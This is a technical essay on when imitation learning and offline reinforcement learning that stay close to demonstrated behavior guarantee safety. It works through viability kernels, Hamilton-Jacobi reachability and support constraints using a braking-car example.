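# When does staying close to demonstrated behavior guarantee safe outcomes?

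## What staying close means and what a guarantee would say

Imitation learning methods teach a machine to do a task from recordings of someone who already does it well. A person drives a car or steers a robot arm, a computer logs each situation and what the person did in it, and a learning program fits a rule to the log. The recordings can also be used for safety, on the reasoning that if a trusted driver never hit anything, a program that only does what the driver did shouldn't either.

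Offline reinforcement learning uses a similar restriction, but for accuracy. In this method, a program searches a fixed set of recordings for behavior that earns a high numerical reward. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the program's reward estimates are inaccurate for actions absent from the recordings, so a search for the highest estimate tends to pick actions whose value the program has overestimated.

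Whether an agent that stays close to demonstrated behavior is safe depends on what "close" means and how strong a guarantee "safe" implies. People use both words in several senses, and an argument that holds for one sense can fail for another.

### A car, a wall and two recordings

A state describes the situation at one moment. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and the dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, s′ = f(s, a). *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, adds a random term to that rule for process noise. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

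Take a car rolling straight toward a wall. Its state has two parts, the distance d to the wall in meters and the speed v in meters per second. Its only action is the braking b, anywhere from 0 (coasting) to 5 m/s². If b stays constant over a step of h seconds, then

d′ = d − vh + ½bh² and v′ = v − bh,

until v reaches zero, after which the car stays put. The car is a standard teaching case in control engineering. Versions of it appear in the tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, and in the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026).

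The demonstrator is the trusted person or controller whose behavior the log records. Suppose the demonstrator makes two runs, both starting 60 m from the wall. In the gentle run, the car approaches at 10 m/s, coasts for two seconds, then brakes at 2 m/s² and stops 15 m from the wall. In the hard run, it approaches at 20 m/s, brakes at the full 5 m/s² from the start and stops 20 m from the wall. The log records an entry every second. Entries from the gentle run include "50 m, 10 m/s, coast" and "40 m, 10 m/s, brake at 2". Entries from the hard run include "60 m, 20 m/s, brake at 5" and, two seconds later, "30 m, 10 m/s, brake at 5".

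An imitator is a policy trained to predict or copy a demonstrator's actions. Behavior cloning trains one by supervised learning, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. Training reduces the average squared difference between the imitator's action and the demonstrator's. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, object that this measure ignores the direction of the error. For the car, braking half a unit too softly gets the same penalty as braking half a unit too hard, though only braking too softly brings the car closer to the wall.

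The agent must avoid the failure set, which contains the states in which the harm has already happened. For a racing car, according to *Safety with Agency* (2025), these are the states in which it has left the track or is touching another vehicle. For the braking car, they are the states with d below zero, so a car that stops at exactly d = 0 has not failed.

The failure set includes only states where failure has already happened, but failure can be unavoidable from a state outside it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of a car that speeds up as it nears a traffic jam. Before the car crashes, it reaches a point where braking can no longer prevent the collision. The viability kernel, the set of states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever, makes this distinction exact.

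### Four things "close" can mean

The most literal test of closeness is a lookup, in which an action counts as close if the log shows the demonstrator taking it in exactly the same state. In the ideal version of this test, an action passes if the demonstrator has any positive probability of taking it in that state. The actions that pass make up the demonstrator's support. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) states the condition as a requirement that the agent's probability for an action be zero wherever the demonstrator's is zero. A finite log shows only part of the support, and very little of it when quantities are continuous. The car's log has no entry at 45 m and 10 m/s, so a strict lookup permits no action there, even though the demonstrator coasted at 50 m and braked gently at 40 m.

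For this reason, many designers instead fit a statistical model to the log and allow an action when its estimated density, roughly its probability per unit of action, exceeds a threshold. The model can fill the gap at 45 m, but may do so incorrectly. Mao and colleagues propose a compromise that needs no such model. In each recorded state, it allows any action within a set distance of a logged action.

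Another option is to compare whole policies and require a small divergence between the agent's action probabilities and the demonstrator's. A common choice is the KL divergence, an asymmetric measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, in nats. This requirement can disagree sharply with the lookup. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, considers a demonstrator who acts uniformly at random. If there are ten actions, an agent that always takes the best one never leaves the support, yet its KL divergence from the demonstrator is ln 10, about 2.3 nats. A tight limit would force it to keep acting at random. A divergence limit can also allow behavior that the lookup would reject. If an agent copies the demonstrator 99 times in 100 and does something wholly unrecorded the hundredth time, its total variation distance from the demonstrator, the largest difference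 between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions, is only 0.01.

Han and colleagues also loosen their limit by applying it on average over the recorded states, because a separate limit for every state could mean infinitely many of them. An agent can meet that average while departing badly from the demonstrator in a few states, and nothing ensures that its behavior in those states is harmless.

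(Anyone who goes on to the literature will find the labels shuffled. What Mao and colleagues call a "support constraint" is the density threshold, their "density constraint" is the limit on divergence, and the lookup is their "sample constraint".)

All of these tests judge a choice, or its probability, in the state where the agent makes it. The fourth meaning of "close" concerns the states themselves. An agent stays close in this sense if the states it visits resemble states in the log. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) explains that an agent in an unfamiliar state behaves in ways its training did not control, and may then drift even further from the states in the log.

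A policy can match the demonstrator's choices and still reach unfamiliar states. Suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction where the demonstrator turned left in 500 of 1,000 recorded runs and right in the other 500. The left turn leads to a corridor that all 500 runs follow. The right turn leads to an open yard, where the runs immediately split among fifty paths, with ten runs on each. We call a choice or position familiar if it occurs in at least 5 percent of all runs. Turning right passes every test of the choice itself, because it occurs in half the runs and a policy that turns each way half the time has exactly zero divergence from the demonstrator at the junction. But past the entrance to the yard, every position occurs in only 1 percent of runs, and nothing the robot does there will take it back to a familiar position.

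The case adapts an illustration from *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022). Their remedy scores an action by the lowest density the agent will have to accept later if it continues as well as it can. The right turn fails by that score at the junction, where the robot can still go left.

States can also resemble the recorded ones when the choices that led to them fail the tests on choices. Suppose the robot could cut across a flower bed and rejoin the corridor. No run contains the shortcut, so its recorded frequency is zero, but it ends in a place the runs do cover. *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets an agent take an unrecorded action like this, provided that it leads to a known state.

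None of the four definitions mentions the failure set. If a demonstrator crashes in one run out of ten, the log contains crashes, and an agent could be close in all four senses and also crash. Kang and colleagues say that they aim to keep learned controllers reliable by keeping them in familiar situations, and that satisfying physical safety constraints is a different goal. Inferring safety from closeness therefore requires facts about the demonstrator and the dynamics.

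### Three strengths of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is that an agent starting from any permitted state never enters the failure set. This guarantee always applies to a model of the system. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. For example, a proof that a car stops in time can't be relied on in the wet if it was derived from a model of a dry road.

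A weaker promise puts a number on the risk. Fix a horizon, meaning the number of steps over which safety is required, and a tolerated failure probability δ. The promise is then

P(no failure at any step from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

Commercial aviation uses a figure of this sort. Hobbs and colleagues report that an event counts as "extremely improbable" there at a probability of one in a billion, which they explain in terms of flight hours.

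A safety probability can cover the whole horizon or a single step, and the difference can be large. In the scheme of Brunke and colleagues, the probabilistic level of safety applies to each time step separately, which can make a system sound much safer than it is. A car that is safe at each step with probability 0.999, independently of the other steps, gets through 1,000 steps without failure only about 37 percent of the time.

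The weakest of the three guarantees limits an average. The designer assigns penalties to bad events and requires the expected total penalty per run to stay at or below a limit. Much of safe reinforcement learning uses this kind of guarantee, partly because an average is easy to optimize. But it permits occasional disasters. For example, if a crash has a penalty of 100, everything else has a penalty of zero, and the limit is 1 per run, an agent that crashes once in every hundred runs meets the requirement.

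An average limit guarantees even less when safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, study language models trained under an average limit of this kind, with costs above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. If a model answers two prompts at costs of −10 and 5, its average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". In one of their experiments, they began with a model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training against the average limit did not improve its safety, whereas training that penalized each unsafe answer separately reduced the number of unsafe answers.

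An average limit can be strict enough to imply a limit on probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) show how in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In its simplest form, their construction requires the expected number of steps that the agent spends in failure during a run to be at most δ. Every run that fails contains at least one such step, so the probability of failing is also at most δ. But limiting the probability to δ doesn't guarantee that the average limit is met. Suppose that one run in a hundred ends in a crash, and each crash counts as fifty failed steps. The failure probability is 0.01, but the expected number of failed steps is 0.5, fifty times the average limit for δ = 0.01. Mestres and colleagues therefore treat the two requirements as different problems.

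Another fix is to constrain the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a limit on expected cost gives no guarantee about worst cases or rare catastrophes. It proposes instead that the trained model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost. This prevents a low average from hiding a greater risk of catastrophe, but the guarantee is only relative to the reference model. If the reference model causes a disaster once in a thousand answers, the trained model may do the same.

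### The question and its assumptions

If a demonstrator stays out of the failure set and an agent stays close to that demonstrator, under what conditions does the agent also stay out, for how long, and with what probability? Cao and colleagues observe that practitioners often answer this by assuming that the cloning is accurate enough and the demonstrator is reliable.

The problem is simplest if we also assume that the agent copies without error, that the log includes near-misses (episodes that come close to the point of no return and recover), and that the same action in the same state always has the same outcome. We further assume that the demonstrator's support is known exactly, not estimated from a finite log, and that the agent has no reward of its own to pursue. Real systems can violate any of these assumptions. The braking car example violates the one about near-misses, because both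 recorded runs end at least 15 m from the wall and neither shows a driver who braked late and only just stopped.

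## Which states can still be kept safe

A car moving at 20 m/s, 30 m from a wall, has not crashed yet, but even if it brakes fully from that moment on, it will hit the wall at 10 m/s. An agent that only avoids the failure set may find out too late that it has entered a state like this.

### Viable states and viable actions

The viability kernel, which leaves out all such states, comes from Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory. *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 2018) distinguishes viable sets of states from invariant ones. A set is viable if, from each of its states, at least one possible path stays inside the set, and invariant if every possible path does. An agent that chooses its own actions needs only viability, because it can pick the path that stays inside. Control engineers call a viable set control-invariant.

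*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) calls a state viable if it is in the kernel, and an action viable if it leads from one viable state to another. Every viable state has at least one viable action. By definition, some endless safe sequence starts at that state, and the rest of the sequence after the first action is also endless and safe, so the next state is viable too. An agent that starts in the kernel and takes a viable action at every step therefore never fails, whatever its other goals. If the same action in the same state always has the same outcome, a single unviable action makes failure certain.

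The kernel is therefore itself control-invariant. It is the largest control-invariant set that contains no failed states, which is how *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) defines it. Every other control-invariant set of non-failed states lies inside the kernel, so finding one gives a cautious estimate of it, as *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) points out. For the braking car, the states with d ≥ v²/4 form such a set, because a driver who brakes at 2 m/s² from any of them stops in time and never leaves the set. But at 20 m/s this set requires 100 m of room, far more than the car needs when it brakes at full force.

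### Removing states round by round

Nobody can check endless sequences of actions one by one. A recursion finds the kernel by discarding states that can't be saved:

1. Start with K₀, the set of all states that have not failed.
2. Remove every state from which no action leads back into the set. The remaining states form K₁.
3. Treat K₁ the same way to get K₂, and continue until a round removes nothing.

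Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write one round as

Kₖ₊₁ = Kₖ ∩ Pre(Kₖ),

where Pre(K) is the set of states with at least one action leading into K. The set Kₖ contains the states from which the agent can avoid failure for at least k more steps.

An integer version of the braking car is small enough to work through by hand. The distance d and speed v are whole numbers. At each step the driver picks a new nonnegative speed v′ that differs from v by at most 1, and the car then moves a distance of v′, so d′ = d − v′. As before, failure means d < 0.

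From the state (5, 4), with distance 5 and speed 4, the driver can move to (2, 3), (1, 4) or (0, 5). None of these has failed, so round 1 keeps (5, 4). Round 1 removes (1, 4) and (0, 5), where even the slowest choice takes the car past the wall, and (0, 2), where the car has no room left but must still move at least 1. Round 2 removes (2, 3), because its only non-failed successor was (0, 2). It keeps (5, 4), because (2, 3) was still in the set when the round began. Round 3 removes (5, 4), because every state the driver could reach from it is now gone.

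With one more unit of distance, at (6, 4), the car stays safe if the driver slows to 3, 2, 1 and then 0. The car passes through (3, 3), (1, 2) and (0, 1), then stays at (0, 0) forever. The table gives the shortest distance still in the set after each round.

| Speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
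| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

If the car can't go faster than 5, round 4 is the last that removes anything. The final distances are stopping distances. A car that starts at speed v and slows by 1 at every step covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 before it stops, which is 6 when v = 4.

### When the recursion reaches the kernel

No round removes a viable state. A viable state always has an action leading to a viable state, so if no earlier round has removed a viable state, the next one can't either. Stopping the recursion early therefore leaves a set that contains the whole kernel and possibly some doomed states.

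Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite time reachability of state-space regions by using feedback control*, asked when feedback can keep a system in a region forever, and studied how the set of states that can be kept there for n steps changes as n grows. Some doomed states may never be removed, because a state can be safe for any given number of steps without being safe forever. Suppose an agent must set a timer to a whole number, as large as it likes, and fails after that many steps. It can survive any given number of steps by choosing a larger number, so no round removes the starting state. But every timer runs out, so the starting state is not in the kernel.

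Wang and Zhang prove that the recursion converges to the kernel under three conditions. The set of non-failed states must be closed, meaning it includes its boundary. The set of actions must be compact, which for ordinary numerical actions means closed and bounded. The dynamics must be continuous, so that a small change in the state or action causes only a small change in the next state. The timer violates the condition on actions because the agent can choose arbitrarily large numbers.

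The proof uses the fact that a nested sequence of nonempty compact sets always has a common member. Let s be a state that survives every round, and let Aₖ be the set of actions that lead from s into Kₖ. Each Aₖ is nonempty, since otherwise the next round would have removed s. Each is also compact, because the dynamics are continuous and Kₖ is closed. The sets Kₖ only shrink, so each Aₖ contains the next. Some action therefore belongs to every Aₖ and leads from s into every Kₖ. The next state then survives every round too, so the agent can keep choosing such actions forever. But in the timer example, Aₖ contains only numbers large enough to last another k steps, and no number belongs to all of these sets.

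The recursion can't be programmed directly for a continuous system because, as *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) notes, it requires operations on arbitrary sets, which a computer can't perform. The standard remedy is an algorithm by the mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre, described in *Approximation of the viability kernel* (1994). It replaces continuous time with short steps and the state space with a grid. The recursion must finish on a finite grid because every round except the last removes at least one grid point.

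An action rarely takes the system exactly to a grid point. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1993), in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case*, therefore enlarge the dynamics slightly, so that an action counts as reaching any grid point close enough to the true next state. They prove that the grid's kernel converges to the true one as the time step and the grid spacing shrink together at suitable rates. On any actual grid, the enlargement tends to include doubtful states. According to *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017), the computed kernel generally contains some points outside the true one, in a proportion that falls as the grid gets finer. The method can therefore class a state as safe when no choice of actions would keep the system safe from there.

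### The kernel of the braking car

The continuous car needs no grid. At its full braking of 5 m/s², a car at speed v stops within v²/10 meters, so define its margin as

m = d − v²/10.

Substituting the car's equations of motion shows that one step of constant braking b reduces this margin by (1 − b/5) times the distance the car travels during the step. Full braking leaves the margin unchanged, coasting reduces it by a meter for every meter traveled, and nothing raises it.

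If m is zero or more, the driver can brake fully and stop m meters short of the wall. If m is negative, it stays negative, so the car can't stop before the wall and eventually hits it. The kernel therefore consists of exactly the states with d ≥ v²/10. At 20 m/s, the car needs at least 40 m. At 30 m, the margin is −10, and full braking reduces the square of the speed to 400 − 2 × 5 × 30 = 100 by the time the car reaches the wall. It crashes at 10 m/s, or faster if the driver brakes more gently.

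The margin also determines which actions are viable. At 60 m and 20 m/s the margin is 20 m, so the driver can coast for one more second and reach 40 m with zero margin, where full braking is the only viable action. At 45 m and 20 m/s the margin is 5 m, and a driver who has to brake at a constant rate for one second must choose at least about 3.6 m/s². In the demonstrator's hard run, the margin stays at 20 m throughout. In the gentle run, it starts at 50 m, drops to 30 m during the two seconds of coasting, and ends at 15 m.

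The edge of the car's kernel also illustrates a theorem that the mathematician Nagumo proved in 1942. The theorem lets us check whether a set is control-invariant without predicting the system's future path. We only need to check that, in each state on the boundary, the direction in which the system is moving does not point out of the set. States in the interior need no check, because a short enough movement in any direction stays inside.

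Nagumo's theorem covers systems without choices, where the state alone fixes the direction of movement. For an agent, it is enough that each boundary state has at least one action that keeps the state in the set. The set of all non-failed car states fails this test, because a car at the wall and still moving at 10 m/s is heading out of the set however hard the driver brakes. The set of states with d ≥ v²/10 passes, because full braking on its boundary moves the state along the curve d = v²/10, while softer braking takes it out of the set.

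Aubin proves the theorem by building a path out of short straight steps and moving to the nearest point of the set after each one. Because the direction of movement never points outward, these corrections become negligible compared with the steps as the steps get shorter. The paths then converge to a path of the system that never leaves the set. The proof requires continuous dynamics, and the set must be closed for the path to continue as long as the state stays finite. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre use a version for agents that also requires the directions available in each state to form a compact, convex set. The car meets this requirement because its braking can take any value from 0 to 5.

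### Measuring safety with Hamilton-Jacobi values

The recursion sorts states into two groups. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, also gives each state a number. The designer picks a function ℓ that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it, such as the signed distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is the smallest ℓ the system will ever reach from that state if the agent acts as well as it can and the disturbance, such as wind or a slippery road, is as harmful as possible.

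Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, compute this backward from the horizon. At the last step the value is ℓ itself. At every earlier step it is

V(s, k) = min( ℓ(s), max over actions a of min over disturbances w of V(s′, k + 1) ),

where s′ is the state that a and w produce together. Without disturbances, this is the earlier recursion with numbers in place of membership. A state has a nonnegative value with k steps to go exactly when it belongs to Kₖ. The states with negative values make up the backward reachable tube, from which failure is inevitable within the horizon. (Feng and colleagues count ℓ = 0 as failure, so their tube also contains the states with value zero. The car that stops exactly at the wall has not failed, so here those states are safe.) As the horizon grows, the tube grows until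 it fills everything outside the kernel.

For the car, ℓ is the distance d to the wall, which becomes negative past the wall, as if the car could drive on. The car never reverses, so its distance is smallest where it stops. Full braking makes this smallest distance as large as possible, d − v²/10, so the value of a state is the margin m. At 30 m and 20 m/s the value is −10, which means the car would need another 10 m to stop before the wall.

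That state can look safe if the horizon is too short. Over one second, its value is 12.5, because a car that brakes fully is still 12.5 m from the wall when the second is over. The value falls to 0 over two seconds and −7.5 over three, then settles at −10 at four seconds, when the car would have stopped. Similarly, the guarantees of the algorithm in *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) hold only once the values have stopped changing, because a state with a positive value may still turn out to be unsafe in a later round.

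The disturbance makes the kernel smaller. If a wet road can reduce braking by up to a fifth, the worst case leaves 4 m/s², and the value becomes d − v²/8. At 20 m/s the car then needs 50 m to stop. This calculation guards against every disturbance within the limit, however unlikely. A kernel for random dynamics has to account for the probabilities instead.

When time is continuous, the backward calculation becomes a partial differential equation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, state it without disturbances as

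0 = min( ℓ − V, ∂V/∂t + max over actions a of ∇V · f(s, a) ),

where f now gives the rate at which the state changes. The last term is the fastest rate at which any action can raise the value. For the car, braking at b changes m at a rate of −v(1 − b/5). This is at most zero, and full braking achieves zero, so V = m satisfies the equation without changing over time. The equation also identifies the safest action, which is the one that attains the maximum. Lee and colleagues assume that the action set is compact and that the dynamics are bounded and don't change abruptly from one state to the next. Under those assumptions, the value function is the only solution in the sense that the theory requires.

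### Computing the kernel for larger systems

The computation needed to find these values on a grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. With 100 grid points for each quantity, the car needs 10,000 points. A quadrotor drone model with 13 quantities, a common test case, would need 10²⁶.

Since 2021, researchers have increasingly used neural networks instead. The first widely used method of this kind, DeepReach, trains a network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. Training adjusts the network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation as closely as possible at sampled states and times, so it needs no examples of safe and unsafe states. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains that the computation required then depends mainly on how complicated the value function is, rather than on the number of quantities in the state. But the network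 recovers the exact values only in the limit where its error in the equation vanishes everywhere, according to *ConDR* (2026), and training never reaches that limit.

A second family of methods learns from the step-by-step recursion. When the horizon is infinite, the recursion has false solutions as well as the true one. If ℓ never falls below −1,000, for example, a constant value of −1,000 satisfies the recursion but marks every state as impossible to keep safe. Starting from ℓ and working backward avoids these false solutions, but training a network only to satisfy the recursion may not. Designers often add a discount factor, which shrinks the influence of later steps and leaves a single solution. Lee and colleagues object that this solution differs from the original value. Their method keeps the problem undiscounted and solves it one time slice after another, starting at the horizon.

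Lee and colleagues also show that the usual way of scoring such solvers can mislead. In a 40-dimensional test with a known solution, the solver with the best overall score, a version of DeepReach guided by simulated runs, was wrong about only 0.25 percent of the states it called safe. They then compared the edge of its safe set with the true edge on 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space. On 72 of them, the solver's edge had the wrong number of separate curves, and on 9 it produced no edge. These slices take up a negligible share of the space, so errors there barely affect the score. But a safety filter, which replaces a proposed action when it fails a safety condition, has to act at the edge. Lee and colleagues' own solver had the wrong number of curves on 27 slices and always produced an edge, though it was wrong about 3 percent of the states it called safe.

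Feng and colleagues tested a solver on problems with up to 80 quantities. On the largest, it accepted about 2.1 percent of the states it should have rejected. They also used random simulations to certify part of the safe region the solver had learned, which means that, with near certainty, at most 1 percent of the starting states in that part lead to failure. In one task, a drone with 13 quantities has to fly through a gate without exceeding its speed limits. The solver classified 3.73 percent of the state space as safe, and the test certified 3.65 percent. The share is small mainly because, from most randomly chosen starting states, gravity pulls the drone past its vertical speed limit whatever it does. Neither of the two rival solvers produced any safe region that passed the test.

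The same method works with images. Feng and colleagues trained a safety filter for a simulated race car. The filter's input is an overhead image of the track around the car, made up of more than 16,000 numbers. Without the filter, a poorly tuned driving program crashed in 56 percent of runs on the training tracks and 48 percent on new ones. With it, the car had no collisions in 50 runs of 40 seconds each. This is strong evidence that the learned values are useful, but 50 runs without a collision can't rule out a failure rate of a few percent.

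A learned edge will be somewhat wrong, so some designers bias the error toward the safe side. *ConDR* trains its network toward an oversized backward reachable tube. Lee and colleagues compute two estimates of each value and keep the lower. For the car, an oversized tube might require 45 m of distance from the wall at 20 m/s, which wastes 5 m of usable road. With an undersized tube that required only 35 m, the car could enter a state from which it hits the wall at about 7 m/s. Neither method guarantees that the trained network errs on the safe side everywhere.

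## When choosing only recorded actions is enough

Computing a viability kernel normally requires a model of the dynamics, but a log of demonstrations can sometimes serve the same purpose without one. Under strict assumptions, the states in the log form a control-invariant set, which an agent can't leave if it picks only recorded actions.

### The exact case

Let the log be a list of entries (s, a, s′), each giving a state, the action a demonstrator took there and the state that followed. Call a state covered if the log has at least one action for it. The argument needs four assumptions:

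1. The same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.
2. The agent observes the whole state.
3. No state in the log is in the failure set.
4. Every next state in the log is itself covered.

Suppose the agent is in a covered state s. It observes the whole state, so it can identify s in the log and choose an action recorded there. The log also contains the state s′ that followed this action. Because the dynamics are deterministic, the agent reaches the same s′, which is also covered and is not a failure. The same reasoning applies at s′, so by induction, an agent that starts in a covered state always stays in covered states and never fails.

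The covered states are thus a control-invariant set without failures. They all lie inside the viability kernel, and every recorded action is viable.

The proof doesn't depend on who took the actions or why the agent picks one over another. The agent can pursue a reward, choose at random or switch between demonstrators. In the integer version of the braking car, suppose one driver starts at distance 10 and speed 3, and passes through (7, 3), (5, 2) and (4, 1) before parking at (4, 0). A bolder driver starts at (10, 4) and passes through (7, 3), (4, 3), (2, 2) and (1, 1) before parking at (1, 0). An agent can safely start like the first driver, switch at (7, 3) and finish like the second, even though neither driver made that whole run.

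The proof doesn't cover averaging the demonstrators' actions, because the average may not be a recorded action. If one driver swerves left around a tree and another swerves right, behavior cloning with squared error learns the average, which is to drive straight into the tree.

A finite log can meet the fourth assumption only if its runs eventually loop, because a run that doesn't loop ends in a state with no action recorded after it. For the two drivers, the loop is the entry in which a parked car stays parked.

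The closest published result comes from offline reinforcement learning. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call a policy batch-constrained if it takes only recorded actions in every state it visits. They call a log coherent if every next state in it is also in the log, except for terminal states, where a run ends. They show that with deterministic dynamics and a coherent log, a batch-constrained policy exists from any recorded starting state. They also prove that the log gives the exact value of a policy under every possible reward if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. This theorem concerns whether values are accurate, not whether outcomes are safe. In many simulators a crash is a terminal state, so a coherent log can contain many crashes.

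### Where the proof breaks

A recording can end before an unviable action leads to failure. For example, the integer car is at (9, 4), the driver keeps the speed at 4, and the recording ends when the car reaches (5, 4). The log shows no failure, but the recursion for the viability kernel removed (5, 4) because the car can no longer stop in time from there. The driver could still have stopped from (9, 4), so keeping the speed at 4 was an unviable action, and nothing in the log marks it as one.

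One repair is to delete every entry whose next state has no recorded action, and repeat until no such entries remain. This is the recursion for the viability kernel with recorded actions in place of all possible ones, and the remaining entries meet the fourth assumption. The repair can waste data. If the recording stops while the car is still rolling, deleting the last entry can leave the one before it leading to a state with no recorded action, so that entry is deleted too. This continues back through the whole run unless it joins another.

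The alternative is to guarantee safety for only a finite number of steps. Wang and Zhang use the fact that if a recording continues for k steps without a violation, the agent can stay safe for at least k steps from the recording's starting state. But an agent that mixes runs may not get those k steps, because it can cross from a long recording into the last entries of a short one. It can count on only the smallest number of recorded steps between its current state and any dead end. Wang and Zhang also distinguish runs cut off by a time limit from runs that ended in failure. Their method uses the safe set learned so far to classify the last state of a cut-off run.

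When states are continuous, the guarantee covers very little, even if the recordings are complete. The proof still works for an agent that starts in exactly a recorded state and repeats the recorded actions exactly. But two recorded runs almost never pass through the same state, so the agent can't switch between them and can only replay one. If the log starts with the car at 60 m, a car that starts at 60.01 m has no guarantee.

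Copying the action from the nearest recorded state can also fail. Suppose a driver 60 m from a wall, moving at 20 m/s, coasts for one second and then brakes fully from 40 m, stopping exactly at the wall. An agent that starts at 59 m at the same speed and copies the coasting reaches 39 m, but it needs 40 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 3 m/s. If the driver had left a margin of a few meters, the same copying would have been harmless.

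It is harder to spot when the agent lacks information that the demonstrator had, because the log can look complete. Suppose the driver knows whether the road is wet. On a dry road, the driver coasts at 60 m from the wall and 20 m/s, as before. On a wet road, where the brakes manage only 4 m/s² and the car needs 50 m to stop, the driver brakes at once. Both choices are safe, but the log records only distance and speed, so it shows both coasting and braking in what looks like the same state. An agent that coasts on the wet road will be 40 m from the wall when it next acts, and will hit the wall at about 9 m/s even if it then brakes fully.

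An imitator can match how often the driver coasts and still crash. If one run in ten is on a wet road, the driver, who coasts only on dry roads and never crashes, coasts in 90 percent of runs. An imitator that coasts 90 percent of the time, whatever the road, has zero KL divergence from the driver when measured from the log, but it coasts on a wet road and crashes in 9 percent of runs.

The agent needs the missing information or a way to infer it. Briefly tapping the brakes would reveal that the road is wet, provided that the agent's state includes what happened in earlier steps. Kang and colleagues extend their method for staying near recorded data to cases with hidden information by using the expected next observation. This adds an error term to their guarantee that depends on how much the next observation varies around that expectation. Their approach is a reasonable way to stay near recorded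 data, but the expected observation can be misleading about safety, because it may look harmless even when one of the hidden possibilities is a crash.

### Every supported action, or only some

The proof used the actual entries of a log. The same reasoning applies to the demonstrator's full support, but we then have to be careful about which of two conditions holds. Take a set C of states that have not failed. The strong condition is that in every state of C, every supported action leads back into C. Any policy that keeps to the support is then safe. The weak condition is that in every state of C, some supported action leads back into C. A safe policy then exists within the support, but the agent has to find it. (These are Aubin's invariant and viable sets again, with the demonstrator's support in place of all possible actions.)

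A demonstrator with zero probability of failure meets the strong condition, at least when there are finitely many actions. With deterministic dynamics, an unviable action makes failure certain, so a demonstrator who takes one with positive probability also fails with positive probability.

Choosing only recorded actions doesn't guarantee safety if the demonstrator takes unsafe actions even rarely. Suppose that at distance 6 and speed 4, the integer car's driver slows to 3 in 99 cases out of 100 and stays at 4 in the other. Slowing leads to (3, 3), from which the car can stop, while staying at 4 leads to (2, 4), from which it can't. The driver therefore crashes from this state 1 percent of the time. An agent rewarded for speed could stay at 4 every time, which is an action the driver sometimes takes, and crash 100 times as often as the driver does from this state.

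When only the weak condition holds, whether a state is safe depends on the policy as well as the state. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines a separate feasible set for each policy, containing the states from which that policy stays safe. A state can satisfy every constraint now and still be outside the set for the policy in use.

Wang and Zhang's method is designed for the weak condition. It labels a recorded transition as good if nothing failed and the next state was in the safe set from the previous round, then keeps the states where good transitions are likely enough. For deterministic dynamics, they consider a set C in which the demonstrator always has at least probability α of taking an action that keeps the state in C. With α = 0.2, the demonstrator could leave C four times out of five. If the estimation errors are small compared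 with α, the final learned set contains all of C and lies inside the viability kernel.

Knowing that a state is in the learned set therefore doesn't tell the agent what to do there, so Wang and Zhang add a check on actions. Their agent starts from a behavior-cloned policy trained on the runs with high reward and low cost. Two networks estimate whether the proposed action leads to a safe continuation, and the agent uses the lower estimate. If the action fails the check, a fallback rule picks another one. Across 17 simulated robot and driving tasks, the agent met the average cost limit in every task and had the lowest average cost of the methods compared. This is good evidence for the check, but an average limit is a weak guarantee because individual runs can still exceed it.

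### Why support constraints in offline learning don't imply safety

In offline reinforcement learning, support constraints, which limit an agent to recorded actions, guard against overestimated values but not against crashes. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on data from another agent while that agent was still learning. Both agents learned from the same data, but the one that couldn't act in the environment did far worse in every trial. It had overestimated the value of unrecorded actions and couldn't correct the mistake by trying them.

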